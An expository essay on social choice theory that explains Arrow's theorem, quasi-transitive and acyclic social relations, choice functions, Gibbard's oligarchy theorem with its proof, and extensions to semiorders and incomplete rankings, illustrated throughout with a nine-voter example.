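# Collective choice without a full social ranking: quasi-transitivity, acyclicity and choice functions

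## What a group's decision rule can be asked to produce

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a common judgement or decision. The group might be an electorate, a committee or a whole society, and its options might be candidates, policies or distributions of income. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) described the field as a general approach to both evaluating social possibilities and choosing among them. A procedure can be good enough for choosing among options but of little use for evaluating them.

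The modern field starts from a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow proved that no procedure can turn every set of individual rankings into a single group ranking while also meeting a few conditions that look mild. But a group doesn't always need a full ranking. A club electing a treasurer, for example, only has to choose one person, without ranking the others. One natural response to Arrow is therefore to require less of the procedure and see what becomes possible.

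### Options, people and preferences

Let X be a finite set of options and n the finite number of people in the group. A menu is any non-empty subset of X, representing the options available on some occasion. If a candidate withdraws, the menu shrinks but X stays the same.

Each person i has a weak preference Rᵢ over the options, where x Rᵢ y means that i finds x at least as good as y. If x Rᵢ y holds but y Rᵢ x does not, i strictly prefers x to y, written x Pᵢ y. If both hold, i is indifferent between them, written x Iᵢ y. Arrow assumed that each person can compare any two options, and that if x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ z, then x Rᵢ z. So everyone ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties. The rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow left strength out because he saw no meaningful way to add one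 person's utility to another's.

A profile is a list of such rankings, one for each person. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles, and nine people can produce more than ten billion.

A collective choice rule assigns to every profile a social preference relation R over the options. Without a subscript, R, P and I stand for the group's weak preference, strict preference and indifference. R compares options in pairs, and the definition does not require these comparisons to form a ranking.

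### Nine voters and a cycle

Suppose nine voters face three options, a, b and c.

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | a, b, c |
| 5 to 7 | b, c, a |
| 8 and 9 | c, a, b |

Under majority rule, the group strictly prefers x to y (x P y) whenever more people strictly prefer x to y than y to x. Here a beats b by 6 to 3 (with voters 1 to 4, 8 and 9 in favor), b beats c by 7 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4. Whichever option the group chooses, a majority prefers another.

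The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Each of the nine voters has an ordinary ranking, agrees with two of the three majority verdicts and rejects the third. The cycle arises because different blocs reject different verdicts.

### Arrow's conditions and his theorem

Majority rule may just be a bad rule. Arrow listed properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules have all of them, rather than testing rules one at a time. The standard modern version has five properties.

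- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a social preference for every logically possible profile.
- Social ordering: at every profile, R is complete and transitive, so it is a ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every person compares x and y the same way in two profiles, then R compares x and y the same way in both.
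- Non-dictatorship: nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preference for any x over any y makes x P y at every profile, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem shows that, with at least three options and finitely many people, any collective choice rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and independence has a dictator.

Gammie (2026), in *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem*, wrote out Sen's version of the proof for Isabelle, a program that checks every step, and stated the assumptions about numbers explicitly. The theorem needs both at least three options and a finite number of people. With only two options, majority rule meets all five conditions, because a cycle requires at least three. With infinitely many people, as Bossert and Suzumura (2009) recount in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, some rules satisfy the other conditions without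 a dictator.

Simple rules can satisfy four of the five conditions. Majority rule fails only social ordering. A rule that copies voter 1's ranking fails only non-dictatorship. A rule that returns a, b, c in that order whatever the voters prefer fails only weak Pareto.

The Borda count fails only independence, and the nine voters show how. Each option gets two points for every first place, one for every second and none for a last, so a and b tie on 10 points and c has 7. Suppose voters 8 and 9 then move c from the top to the middle, so that they rank a, c, b. No voter has changed their ranking of a against b, but a now has 12 points and b still has 10, so a moves ahead of b because two voters moved c down.

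People have disputed most of the conditions, and some of the disputes clarify what the conditions mean. Arrow required an unrestricted domain because we choose a rule before we know what people will want. That reason doesn't apply where we already know something about their preferences. If the options are ways to divide a pie and everyone cares only about their own slice, the rule doesn't have to handle people who want less pie (Arrow made this point himself).

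Non-dictatorship also depends on unrestricted domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Zelig, a committee member with no opinions who always copies a neighbour. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig is always on the winning side, so he counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense even though he has the least influence of the three. Once every profile is possible, including those where Zelig disagrees with both other members, he no longer counts as a dictator.

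Independence causes the most confusion, partly because of how Arrow motivated it. It requires that the group's decision between two options stay the same when people change only their preferences about other options. Arrow's example was an election in which a candidate dies after the votes are in. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. But this example changes the menu of available options while preferences stay fixed, so it bears on a separate question, how a group's choices from different menus should be consistent with each other.

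*Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley 2022) describes two main responses to the theorem. Many welfare economists let the rule use comparisons of utility between people, which takes them outside Arrow's framework, where the only inputs are rankings. Many voting theorists keep the rankings but use rules that violate independence, often drastically. A third option is to keep the inputs and the other conditions, and relax the requirement that the rule produce a social ordering. It was never obvious that a group should have a ranking, so this option gives up less than it may seem to. James Buchanan objected as early as 1954 that Arrow had carried a property of individual choice over to groups.

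### Weaker outputs, one step at a time

The four relevant kinds of output, from strongest to weakest, are a complete and transitive ranking, a quasi-transitive relation, an acyclic relation, and a choice function. The nine voters can illustrate all four. Suppose an option needs a minimum number of votes to beat another, and the two tie if neither reaches it. As that minimum rises from a bare majority, the wins that form the cycle turn into ties one at a time.

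| Votes needed to win a pair | Resulting relation | Strongest property it has |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a P b, b P c, c P a | none: a cycle |
| 6 | a P b, b P c, a I c | acyclic |
| 7 | b P c, a I b, a I c | quasi-transitive |
| 8 | a I b, b I c, a I c | transitive |

Arrow wanted a complete and transitive ranking. Completeness means that for all x and y, x R y or y R x. Transitivity means that for all x, y and z, if x R y and y R z, then x R z. Because R includes ties, transitivity constrains indifference as well as strict preference, so if a ties with b and b ties with c, then a has to tie with c. When an option needs eight votes to beat another, the nine voters do get a ranking, but it is not very informative because all three options tie.

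Quasi-transitivity, a term Sen coined, applies the same condition to strict preference alone: for all x, y and z, if x P y and y P z, then x P z. Indifference no longer has to be transitive. If a win requires seven votes, the only remaining win is b over c. Quasi-transitivity then holds trivially, because there are no two wins to chain together. Transitivity fails, because c R a and a R b would require c R b, but the group strictly prefers b to c.

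A tie that does not carry over is less strange than it looks. Bossert and Suzumura point to an example from the psychologist Duncan Luce about sugar in coffee. Line up many cups, each with a few grains more sugar than the last. A drinker cannot tell neighbouring cups apart and so is indifferent between them, but may have a firm preference between the two ends of the row. If individuals can be like this, it seems harsh to forbid it in groups. (What the relaxation buys is another matter. Allan Gibbard proved that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, it replaces the dictator with an oligarchy.)

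Acyclicity is a weaker requirement still. It rules out only chains of strict preference that lead back to their start, with x₁ P x₂, x₂ P x₃ and so on up to xₖ P x₁. If one option needs six votes to beat another, a beats b, b beats c, and a ties with c. Quasi-transitivity fails because it would require a to beat c. Acyclicity holds because no chain of strict preference leads from c back to a.

As the table shows, you have to turn at least one win in a three-option cycle into a tie to make it acyclic, and at least two to make it quasi-transitive. Bossert and Suzumura note that any one, or any two, will do, so the cycle itself doesn't determine which wins to give up. One way to choose is to raise the threshold for a win, which turns the narrowest win into a tie first.

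These labels describe the relation only at this one profile. A collective choice rule is acyclic only if the relation it returns is acyclic at every profile, and a rule that requires six votes fails that test. If the nine voters form three equal blocs with the same three rankings, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 6 to 3, so the cycle returns.

A choice function, as defined in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (Holliday, Norman and colleagues, 2022), assigns to every menu S a non-empty subset C(S) of S, which we can read as the acceptable options on that menu. It doesn't require a relation, but any complete and acyclic relation R on a finite set yields a choice function if we define C(S) as the set of all x in S such that x R y for all y in S.

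Not every choice function comes from a relation, as the same nine voters show. Suppose the group chooses from each menu the option that the most voters rank first among those available. From all three, it chooses a, with 4 first places against 3 for b and 2 for c. From a and b it chooses a, from b and c it chooses b, and from a and c it chooses c, by 5 to 4. This is a valid choice function, but no relation R generates it. If a is chosen from all three options, then a R c, so a should also be acceptable when only a and c are on the menu, but the group then chooses c alone.

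The same problem can arise without counting first places. Any choice function that follows the majority on pairs will have it here, whatever it picks from the full menu, because every option in this profile loses a pairwise vote to some other. Holliday and colleagues illustrate this with Condorcet's three voters, whose rankings are abc, bca and cab. A procedure that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must choose all three candidates, even though each loses a two-way contest.

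### Why acyclicity is the floor for a relation

Acyclicity is the weakest condition under which a relation is still a reliable guide to choice. Dropping it would allow the relation to contain cycles.

An option is unbeaten in a menu if nothing else on that menu is strictly preferred to it. For a complete relation, this is the same as being at least as good as everything on the menu. On a finite set of options, every menu has an unbeaten option if and only if the relation is acyclic. Nishimura and Ok (2022) state this result as a lemma in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations* and call it well known and easy to prove.

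For one direction, suppose the relation is acyclic. We start from any option on the menu and, as long as another option on the menu beats the current one, we move to that option. Each move follows a strict preference, so we can never return to an earlier option without completing a cycle. Since the relation has no cycles and the menu is finite, the process must end at an unbeaten option.

Conversely, if there is a cycle, the menu containing exactly the options in that cycle has no unbeaten option, because each loses to a neighbour in the cycle. In the nine-voter example under majority rule, this menu is {a, b, c}.

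The walk relies on the menu being finite. If the options are all the whole numbers and a larger number is always better, the relation is transitive but has no unbeaten option.

The result also concerns every possible menu. If a fourth option d beats a, b and c, the full menu has an unbeaten option despite the cycle among those three. The group lacks an unbeaten option only if d drops out. Likewise, if the group always chooses between two options, a cycle among three never leaves it without an unbeaten option. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) accordingly states that acyclic strict preference is necessary and sufficient for deriving choices from a relation, provided that every finite set of options is feasible. Someone who designs a rule without knowing which options will still be available when the decision is made should probably assume that any menu can come up.

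### Rank, compare or choose

Before looking at any theorem, the designer of a rule therefore has to decide whether the group must rank all the alternatives, compare them in pairs, or only choose among them.

Some groups need the whole ranking. A panel may, for example, assess grant applications before anyone knows the budget. When the money arrives, an administrator funds applications from the top of the list down until it runs out, so the order has to be right wherever the cutoff falls. A quasi-transitive relation is not enough for this, because it allows b to beat c while a ties with both. The list then has no place for a, since putting it level with b would put it above c, and putting it level with c would put it below b.

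Other groups need only verdicts on pairs. An association that occasionally votes on whether to replace its current rules with a proposed alternative doesn't need to rank all possible rulebooks. But it makes these comparisons one after another, so a cycle can bring it back to rules it has already replaced. If the nine voters start with a, a majority replaces it with c, a later majority replaces c with b, and a third brings back a. Acyclicity is enough to rule this out. With finitely many possible rulebooks and no cycles, a series of strict improvements must end.

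An election to a single office needs a winner and some way to break a tie, but it doesn't need to rank the losers. Because the candidates change from one election to the next, the method must work for any slate. A choice function provides such a method, and can do so even when majority preferences form a cycle. It can also behave in ways that voters may find hard to accept. If the nine voters elect whoever has the most first places, a wins. If b withdraws before the vote, voters 5 to 7 switch to c, and c beats a by 5 to 4, although nobody has changed their mind about a or c.

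## Requiring only strict preference to be transitive: rule by oligarchy

Suppose we keep Arrow's other conditions but require social preference to be quasi-transitive instead of fully transitive. Strict preference must then be transitive, but indifference need not be.

Requiring only strict preference to be transitive makes it possible to avoid a dictator. Amartya Sen proved this in 1969 by giving an example of a rule that meets the relaxed conditions and has no dictator. He conceded, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that the rule would not have wide appeal. His proof left open whether a better rule could meet the same conditions.

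### Sen's Pareto extension rule

Under Sen's rule, society strictly prefers x to y if at least one person strictly prefers x to y and nobody strictly prefers y to x. Two options tie if some people strictly prefer one and others strictly prefer the other, or if everyone is indifferent between them.

Most of Arrow's conditions are quick to check. The rule gives a result for any profile, and its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, so unrestricted domain and independence hold. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, then nobody prefers y, so weak Pareto holds. A group of two or more has no dictator, because if one person strictly prefers x to y, anyone with the opposite preference can force a social tie.

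To prove quasi-transitivity, suppose x P y and y P z. Then everyone finds x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, so everyone finds x at least as good as z. At least one person strictly prefers x to y, and that person must also strictly prefer x to z. Hence x P z.

The nine voters show why Sen didn't expect much enthusiasm. They disagree about every pair, so all three options tie under the rule. Now suppose voters 8 and 9 change their ranking to a, b, c. All nine then prefer b to c, so b P c. But a still ties with both, because voters 5 to 7 put it last and the other six put it first. The social relation is now quasi-transitive but no longer a ranking.

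A quasi-transitive relation has no cycles, so a group can always use it to choose, which Gammie also confirmed with a computer-checked proof. But it may leave far too many options unbeaten. For example, three people can divide ten identical slices of pie in 66 ways. If each person cares only about their own share, any change from one division to another makes someone worse off, so Sen's rule ranks all 66 divisions as equally good, including the three in which one person gets the whole pie.

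### What Gibbard proved

Allan Gibbard, then a graduate student in philosophy at Harvard, showed that other rules of this kind share the problem with Sen's rule. In *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (1984), Weymark restated Gibbard's theorem and gave a new proof. Suppose there are at least three options and finitely many people, and a collective choice rule returns a complete and quasi-transitive relation at every profile. If the rule also satisfies weak Pareto and independence, there is exactly one group G with both of the following powers.

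- If every member of G strictly prefers x to y, then x P y, whatever anyone else wants.
- If any member of G strictly prefers x to y, then society does not strictly prefer y to x.

Such a group is an oligarchy. The first power makes it a decisive coalition, and the second gives each member a veto. A member can veto only with a strict preference, so an indifferent member blocks nothing. When two members have opposite strict preferences over a pair of alternatives, each blocks the other and society ranks the two alternatives as tied.

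People outside the oligarchy can therefore affect a pair only when at least one oligarch is indifferent and no two oligarchs rank the pair in opposite ways. The theorem leaves those cases open. For example, a rule might let the outsiders decide any pair on which every oligarch is indifferent.

Suppose voters 1 and 5 form an oligarchy in the nine-voter profile. Voter 1 ranks a, b, c and voter 5 ranks b, c, a.

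| Pair | Voter 1 prefers | Voter 5 prefers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | b | a I b |
| b and c | b | b | b P c |
| a and c | a | c | a I c |

The two voters agree only that b is better than c, so society strictly prefers b to c and is indifferent between a and b and between a and c. It may choose either a or b. Six of the nine voters prefer a to b, but society remains indifferent between them because voter 5 prefers b. Even if the other seven voters all moved c to the top of their rankings, society would still strictly prefer b to c.

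Sen's rule fits the theorem too, with everyone in the oligarchy. At the other extreme, a dictator is an oligarchy of one.

### The proof

The proof starts with a coalition that is "almost decisive" for x over y, meaning that x P y holds whenever all its members strictly prefer x to y and everyone else strictly prefers y to x. Any coalition with this power over one pair is decisive on every pair.

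To see this, suppose there is a third option z and every member of the coalition ranks x above y and y above z. Everyone else puts y above both x and z, and ranks x against z however they like. The coalition prevails on x over y when everyone outside it has the opposite preference, so x P y. Everybody prefers y to z, so weak Pareto gives y P z. Strict social preference is transitive, hence x P z. By independence, this result can depend only on how people rank x and z, and we put no restriction on how outsiders rank those two. So x P z holds whenever all the members prefer x to z, which means the coalition is decisive for x over z.

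In a similar profile, the members rank z first, then x, then y, and everyone else puts both z and y above x. Then z P x by weak Pareto and x P y as before, so z P y, and the coalition is decisive for z over y. Repeating these two steps makes the coalition decisive for every pair. For example, from x over y we get x over z, from x over z we get y over z, and from y over z we get y over x.

Arrow's theorem also relies on this lemma. Weymark points out that the lemma requires only quasi-transitivity, so this part of Arrow's argument still holds when the ranking requirement is relaxed.

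Next, if two coalitions are decisive, so is the set of people who belong to both. We can prove this with the nine-voter profile. Suppose voters 1 to 4, 8 and 9 form one decisive coalition and voters 1 to 7 form another.

| Voters | Coalition | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | both | a, b, c |
| 8 and 9 | only the coalition of six | c, a, b |
| 5 to 7 | only the coalition of seven | b, c, a |

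Everyone in the coalition of six prefers a to b, so a P b. Everyone in the coalition of seven prefers b to c, so b P c. Quasi-transitivity then requires a P c. But only voters 1 to 4 prefer a to c, and the other five all prefer c to a. Voters 1 to 4 therefore get a ranked above c even though everyone else opposes it, so by the lemma they are decisive on every pair.

The same construction works for any two decisive coalitions if people outside both rank c above b above a. It also shows that the two coalitions must share a member. If they didn't, everyone would prefer c to a, so weak Pareto would give c P a at the same profile where quasi-transitivity gives a P c.

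By weak Pareto the whole group is decisive, so there is at least one decisive coalition. Since the group is finite, there are only finitely many of them, and we can intersect them one after another. What remains is a coalition G that is decisive, has at least one member, and lies inside every other decisive coalition. (With infinitely many people there may be no smallest decisive coalition, and the argument breaks down here.)

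We still have to show that each member of G has a veto. Suppose some member strictly prefers x to y, but y P x. Following Weymark, we add a third option w and arrange the rankings as follows, without changing how anyone ranks x against y.

| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Members of G who prefer x to y | x, w, y |
| Members of G who prefer y to x | y, x, w |
| Members of G who are indifferent between x and y | x and y level, then w |
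| Everyone outside G | w above y, with x wherever their view of x and y requires |

By independence, y P x still holds. All of G prefers x to w, so x P w, and quasi-transitivity gives y P w. But the only people who prefer y to w are the members of G who don't prefer x to y. Everyone else prefers w to y. If there are such members, y P w holds even though everyone else prefers w to y, which makes them decisive on every pair. This is impossible, because they are a smaller coalition than G, and G lies inside every decisive coalition. If there are no such members, everyone prefers w to y, and y P w contradicts weak Pareto. In both cases, y P x cannot hold.

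The oligarchy is unique. If there were two, one would have a member outside the other. If that person prefers y to x while every member of the other oligarchy prefers x to y, the other oligarchy's decisiveness requires x P y, but that person's veto rules it out.

The proof also shows that a coalition is decisive if and only if it contains all of G, since any oligarch left out could block it. The decisive coalitions therefore form a filter, which means that the whole group is decisive, the empty set is not, adding people to a decisive coalition leaves it decisive, and the members shared by any two decisive coalitions also form a decisive coalition. Weymark credits Bengt Hansson and Donald Brown with deriving oligarchy theorems from the theory of filters in the mid-1970s.

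### Why a full ranking leaves one oligarch

Arrow's theorem now follows in a few lines. Suppose a rule has an oligarchy of two or more. Let one oligarch rank a, b, c and everyone else b, c, a, as voters 1 and 5 do. Then b P c, while a ties with both. If indifference also had to be transitive, these ties would make b tie with c, which contradicts b P c. An unrestricted domain includes this profile, so a rule that always returns a ranking cannot have two or more oligarchs. It still has an oligarchy, because every ranking is quasi-transitive, so the oligarchy has one member, who is a dictator.

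Because the relation must be complete, a and b are tied when the oligarchs disagree about them. If a rule could leave a and b unranked, it could have several oligarchs and still produce a transitive relation.

### What equal treatment requires

Most groups that don't want a dictator also want to treat their members alike. The standard condition for this is anonymity, which requires the social relation to stay the same when two people swap rankings. Under anonymity, the oligarchy must include everybody. Otherwise, swapping the roles of a member and a non-member would produce a second oligarchy, but there can be only one.

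So an anonymous rule has to give every member a veto, and no threshold short of unanimity works. If eight votes out of nine were enough, any eight voters would be decisive. Two different sets of eight have seven people in common, so if the relation were always quasi-transitive, those seven would be decisive too. Repeating the argument reduces seven to six, and eventually produces two decisive coalitions with no members in common, which is impossible.

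The threshold fails, for example, when seven voters rank a, b, c, one ranks b, c, a and one ranks c, a, b. Then a beats b and b beats c, each by 8 to 1, but a gets only seven votes against c, so a and c tie. Quasi-transitivity would require a to beat c.

Sen strengthened this result in 1970 by using strong Pareto, a slightly more demanding version of the Pareto condition. It requires that if everyone finds x at least as good as y, then so does society, and if at least one person also strictly prefers x, then x P y. The Pareto extension rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and the other conditions. Weymark derives this from Gibbard's theorem in a few lines. Anonymity puts everyone in the oligarchy, so any disagreement produces a tie, and strong Pareto settles the pairs on which nobody disagrees.

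### Wide power or clear verdicts

Someone who insists on quasi-transitivity and Arrow's other conditions can still choose how many people belong to the oligarchy. Most people have almost no say if it is small, but the members of a large oligarchy will seldom agree on anything.

In a simple model, the oligarchs quickly become less likely to agree as their number grows. Suppose each of k oligarchs is equally likely to prefer x to y or y to x, independently of the others. All k prefer x with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and all k prefer y with the same probability, so society has a strict preference with probability 2 × 2⁻ᵏ = 2¹⁻ᵏ. For nine oligarchs, that is 1 in 256.

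We can also ask how far the oligarchy narrows down a longer menu. Suppose there are ten options and each oligarch is equally likely to rank them in any order. An option is acceptable unless all the oligarchs prefer some other option to it. For two oligarchs, we can find the average number of acceptable options by listing all ten from one oligarch's best to worst. The jth option is acceptable only if the other oligarch prefers it to all the options before it, which has probability 1/j. The average is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. Extending the calculation to larger oligarchies gives the last column of this table.

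| Oligarchs | Chance of a strict preference on a pair | Average number of acceptable options out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 8.1 |
| 9 | 1/256 | 9.8 |

An oligarchy of two does useful work here, since it discards about seven options out of ten. An oligarchy of nine discards almost nothing.

People in the same group often agree, so ties are less common than if preferences were coin flips, but it takes a lot of agreement to make them rare. If each oligarch independently has a 90 percent chance of preferring x to y, two oligarchs produce a strict social preference 82 percent of the time, but nine do so only about 39 percent of the time. In an electorate of thousands, any realistic amount of disagreement leaves nearly all alternatives tied.

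Gibbard himself called the result "a dilemma as embarrassing as Arrow's" in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014). The abstract of Gibbard's other paper on the theorem, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), describes the oligarchy as "a vastly unsatisfactory system". The Stanford Encyclopedia also concludes that requiring only strict preference to be transitive is not a promising way around Arrow's theorem.

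For large groups this seems right to me­asure against any ordinary idea of voting, but some small bodies have good reasons to want unanimity.

Two parents choosing a school, or a few partners deciding whether to merge their firm, may not want to override anyone who has to live with the result. In a group that small, requiring everyone's consent causes only modest indecision, as the table shows. A tie also accurately records that the members disagree. And the model holds preferences fixed, whereas people who need each other's consent have a reason to keep talking until somebody changes their mind.

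Criminal juries are the usual example of unanimity rule, and many courts require their verdicts to be unanimous. But Gibbard's theorem applies only when there are at least three options, and a jury that can only convict or acquit has two. Majority rule would give such a jury consistent verdicts. Courts that require unanimity do so for other reasons, chiefly to avoid convicting innocent people. The example supports the view that unanimity can be worth its drawbacks, but it doesn't show that anyone would accept them to get quasi-transitivity.

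Even a body that favors unanimity needs a way to choose when its options tie. It can draw lots, let a chair decide, or take a majority vote. A chair who breaks ties has considerable power that the social relation doesn't show. If the nine voters under Sen's rule broke ties by majority vote, the majority would decide every pair, because every pair ties, and the cycle would return.

### The seminar paper and the Polish veto

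Gibbard found the theorem while taking a Harvard graduate seminar that Arrow, Sen and the philosopher John Rawls taught together in 1968–69. In *Allan Gibbard* (2021), an interview by Adler and Weymark, he recalls that Rawls told him the seminar was only for economics students, and that he insisted on coming anyway. Sen spent one session making the case for weakening transitivity to quasi-transitivity. Gibbard replied in his term paper, which won a prize for the year's best paper in an economics course or seminar. Weymark (2014), in *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper*, dates the paper to December 1968 or January 1969.

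Gibbard didn't publish the theorem. As far as he knew, Sen had made the proposal only in a lecture, and Gibbard worried that there was nothing in print to respond to. In 1969 the philosopher Frederic Schick published an article arguing that Arrow was wrong to require social indifference to be transitive. Around 1970, as an assistant professor at the University of Chicago, Gibbard rewrote the theorem as a reply to Schick.

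He never submitted that version either. He told Adler and Weymark that he saw little point in duplicating what others had done. Hugo Sonnenschein had sent him a paper, written with Andreu Mas-Colell, that already contained the result, and Ashok Guha had also proved it. Both papers came out in 1972, and Hansson's proof followed in 1976. Economists kept citing Gibbard's unpublished paper, and both versions appeared in journals in 2014, some 45 years after he wrote the first.

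The name "liberum veto oligarchy" came from his childhood reading about Polish history. In the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could stop a session by objecting, which also voided the laws the session had already passed. A deputy first broke up a session this way in 1652. Over the next century others did it so often that many sessions passed no laws, and the constitution of 1791 abolished the practice.

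The comparison is apt but not exact, because a Polish veto left the existing law in force, whereas an oligarch's veto produces a tie, which favors neither option. The difference disappears if a group keeps its current arrangement until something beats it. Suppose the nine voters do this under Sen's rule and currently have c. Seven prefer b, but voters 8 and 9 object, so c stays. If they had started with a or b, that option would have stayed instead.

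## Requirements between a ranking and quasi-transitivity, and incomplete rankings

Gibbard's theorem covers every rule whose strict social preference is transitive, so a rule that meets a condition stricter than this but weaker than requiring a full ranking also has an oligarchy. The open question is how many members that oligarchy can have. An obvious candidate for such a condition comes from the idea that first made intransitive indifference seem reasonable, namely that some differences are too small to notice.

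### Semiorders and interval orders

Suppose Luce's coffee drinker likes sugar but can only taste differences of more than 3 grams. Among cups with 0, 2, 4 and 6 grams, the drinker prefers 4 to 0, 6 to 0 and 6 to 2, and is indifferent between the other pairs. This relation is a semiorder, which means that each option x has a number u(x), and x P y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + t, with the same threshold t for all pairs.

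An interval order is more permissive. Each option has a range of values, and x P y exactly when all of x's range lies above all of y's. Suppose a club rates three familiar candidates for treasurer at 3, 5 and 7, and a newcomer somewhere between 2 and 8. The newcomer ties with all three, although the candidate rated 7 beats the one rated 5, who beats the one rated 3. No fixed threshold could produce this, because the top and bottom of the three would have to be more than two thresholds apart, and the newcomer could not be within one threshold of both.

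On a finite set of options, we can state both ideas without numbers.

- Interval-order condition: if x P y and z P w, then x P w or z P y.
- Semi-transitivity: if x P y and y P z, then for every option w, x P w or w P z.

An interval order satisfies the first condition and a semiorder satisfies both. Either condition implies quasi-transitivity. For instance, setting z = y in the first gives "if x P y and y P w, then x P w", because y cannot beat itself. With only three options, every quasi-transitive relation is a semiorder, so Gibbard's oligarchies are all still allowed.

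### A fourth option brings back the dictator

Suppose a town needs a river crossing and has four options: a cheap bridge (x), an expensive bridge (y), a cheap tunnel (z) and an expensive tunnel (w). All the oligarchs prefer the cheap bridge to the expensive one, and likewise for the tunnels. But oligarch i prefers either tunnel to either bridge, and oligarch j prefers either bridge to either tunnel.

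| Oligarch | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| i | z, w, x, y |
| j | x, y, z, w |

Since the oligarchs agree about price, x P y and z P w. An interval order would then require x P w or z P y. But oligarch i prefers w to x and so vetoes x P w, while j prefers y to z and vetoes z P y, so the social preference at this profile is not an interval order. A rule that returns an interval order at every profile can therefore have only one oligarch, who is a dictator.

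Semi-transitivity has the same effect without the interval-order condition. Let oligarch i rank w, x, y, z, let oligarch j rank x, y, z, w, and let any other oligarchs put x above y and y above z. Then x P y and y P z, but i blocks x P w and j blocks w P z.

This argument is short once we have Gibbard's theorem. Two economists had asserted the result for semiorders by the mid-1970s, but Blair and Pollak's *Collective rationality and dictatorship* (1979) reports that one gave no proof and the other's proof was wrong. Their paper proves it, as does Julian Blau's *Semiorders and collective choice* (1979), which followed theirs in the same journal issue. Sen had written that Arrow's result depended crucially on full transitivity, and the theorem for semiorders showed that it doesn't.

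A requirement only slightly stronger than quasi-transitivity is enough to rule out the oligarchy. If we ignore the names of the options, quasi-transitive relations on four options come in 16 patterns. Requiring a full ranking excludes eight of these, requiring a semiorder excludes two, and requiring an interval order excludes only one. That one is the pattern in the town example, where x beats y, z beats w and every other pair ties.

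Blair and Pollak concluded that, in a sense, any requirement stronger than quasi-transitivity implies a dictator. We can see why when there are at most five options. If two oligarchs have strict preferences, society prefers one option to another exactly when both of them do, and every quasi-transitive relation on up to five options can be produced this way from some pair of rankings. Suppose a requirement excludes one of these relations. If the oligarchy has at least two members, we can give one of them the first ranking of the pair and the rest the second, and society then has the excluded relation.

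There are exceptions with six options. Suppose d beats b and c, e beats a and c, f beats a and b, and all other pairs tie. For a to tie with d, b with e, and c with f, some oligarch must put a above d, some oligarch b above e, and some oligarch c above f. Nobody can do two of these at once. For example, anyone who put a above d and b above e would have a cycle, with a above d, d above b, b above e and e above a. So this relation needs three oligarchs, and a requirement that excluded only relations like it would permit an oligarchy of two, though it is hard to think of a reason to want such a requirement.

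Voters themselves may be unable to notice small differences, so suppose the rule accepts semiorders from individuals as well as rankings. The rule still has a dictator when everyone submits a ranking, because every ranking is also a semiorder. Any combination of opinions about two options can also occur when everyone submits a ranking, so by independence that person is a dictator at the other profiles too.

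### Ties and gaps

We can also weaken Arrow's requirement by keeping transitivity and dropping completeness. The social relation may then leave two options x and y unranked, so that neither x R y nor y R x holds. Eisermann (2018), in *Arrovian Juntas*, distinguishes this non-comparability, where the comparison remains undecided, from indifference, which is a conviction that the two options are equally good.

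Improving one option slightly can show whether two options are equally good or society hasn't decided between them. If they are equally good, a small improvement to one should make it better than the other. In the town, Sen's rule makes the expensive tunnel tie with both the expensive bridge and the cheap bridge, although everyone prefers the cheap bridge to the expensive one. This is odd if a tie means equal value, but natural if the town hasn't decided whether it wants a bridge or a tunnel.

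Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, find transitivity more compelling than completeness. They cite Robert Aumann's view that completeness is perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. They think the case against it is, if anything, stronger for groups than for individuals. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, follow Sen in arguing that a partial ordering can lead to practical solutions where people don't fully agree. Their examples are climate policy and pandemics, where people differ over how much inequality matters.

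### Weymark's theorem for incomplete rankings

Weymark proved that there is still exactly one oligarchy if a rule always returns a transitive relation, complete or not, and meets Gibbard's other conditions. Its members' veto is slightly stronger than in Gibbard's theorem. If any member strictly prefers x to y, society ranks y neither above x nor level with it. When two members have opposite strict preferences over a pair, society therefore leaves the pair unranked, whereas in Gibbard's theorem it would be tied.

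Gibbard's proof needs one change, in the step that establishes the veto. There it is enough to suppose that y R x against an oligarch's wishes, rather than y P x, because with full transitivity, y R x and x P w imply y P w.

Weymark also proved a more general version in which the relation need only be quasi-transitive and may be incomplete. There is still a unique oligarchy, but when its members disagree about two alternatives, the relation can leave them either tied or unranked.

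If we also require anonymity and strong Pareto, only one transitive rule is left, which Weymark calls the strong Pareto rule. It ranks x at least as good as y exactly when everyone does. In the town, if everyone is an oligarch, the cheap bridge beats the expensive bridge, the cheap tunnel beats the expensive tunnel, and the other four pairs stay unranked.

None of this makes the group more decisive. Weymark points out that when no individual is indifferent between any options, an oligarchy leaves the same options unbeaten whether its disagreements count as ties or as gaps. The town still has to pick between a cheap bridge and a cheap tunnel, though it now has a more accurate record of its preferences.

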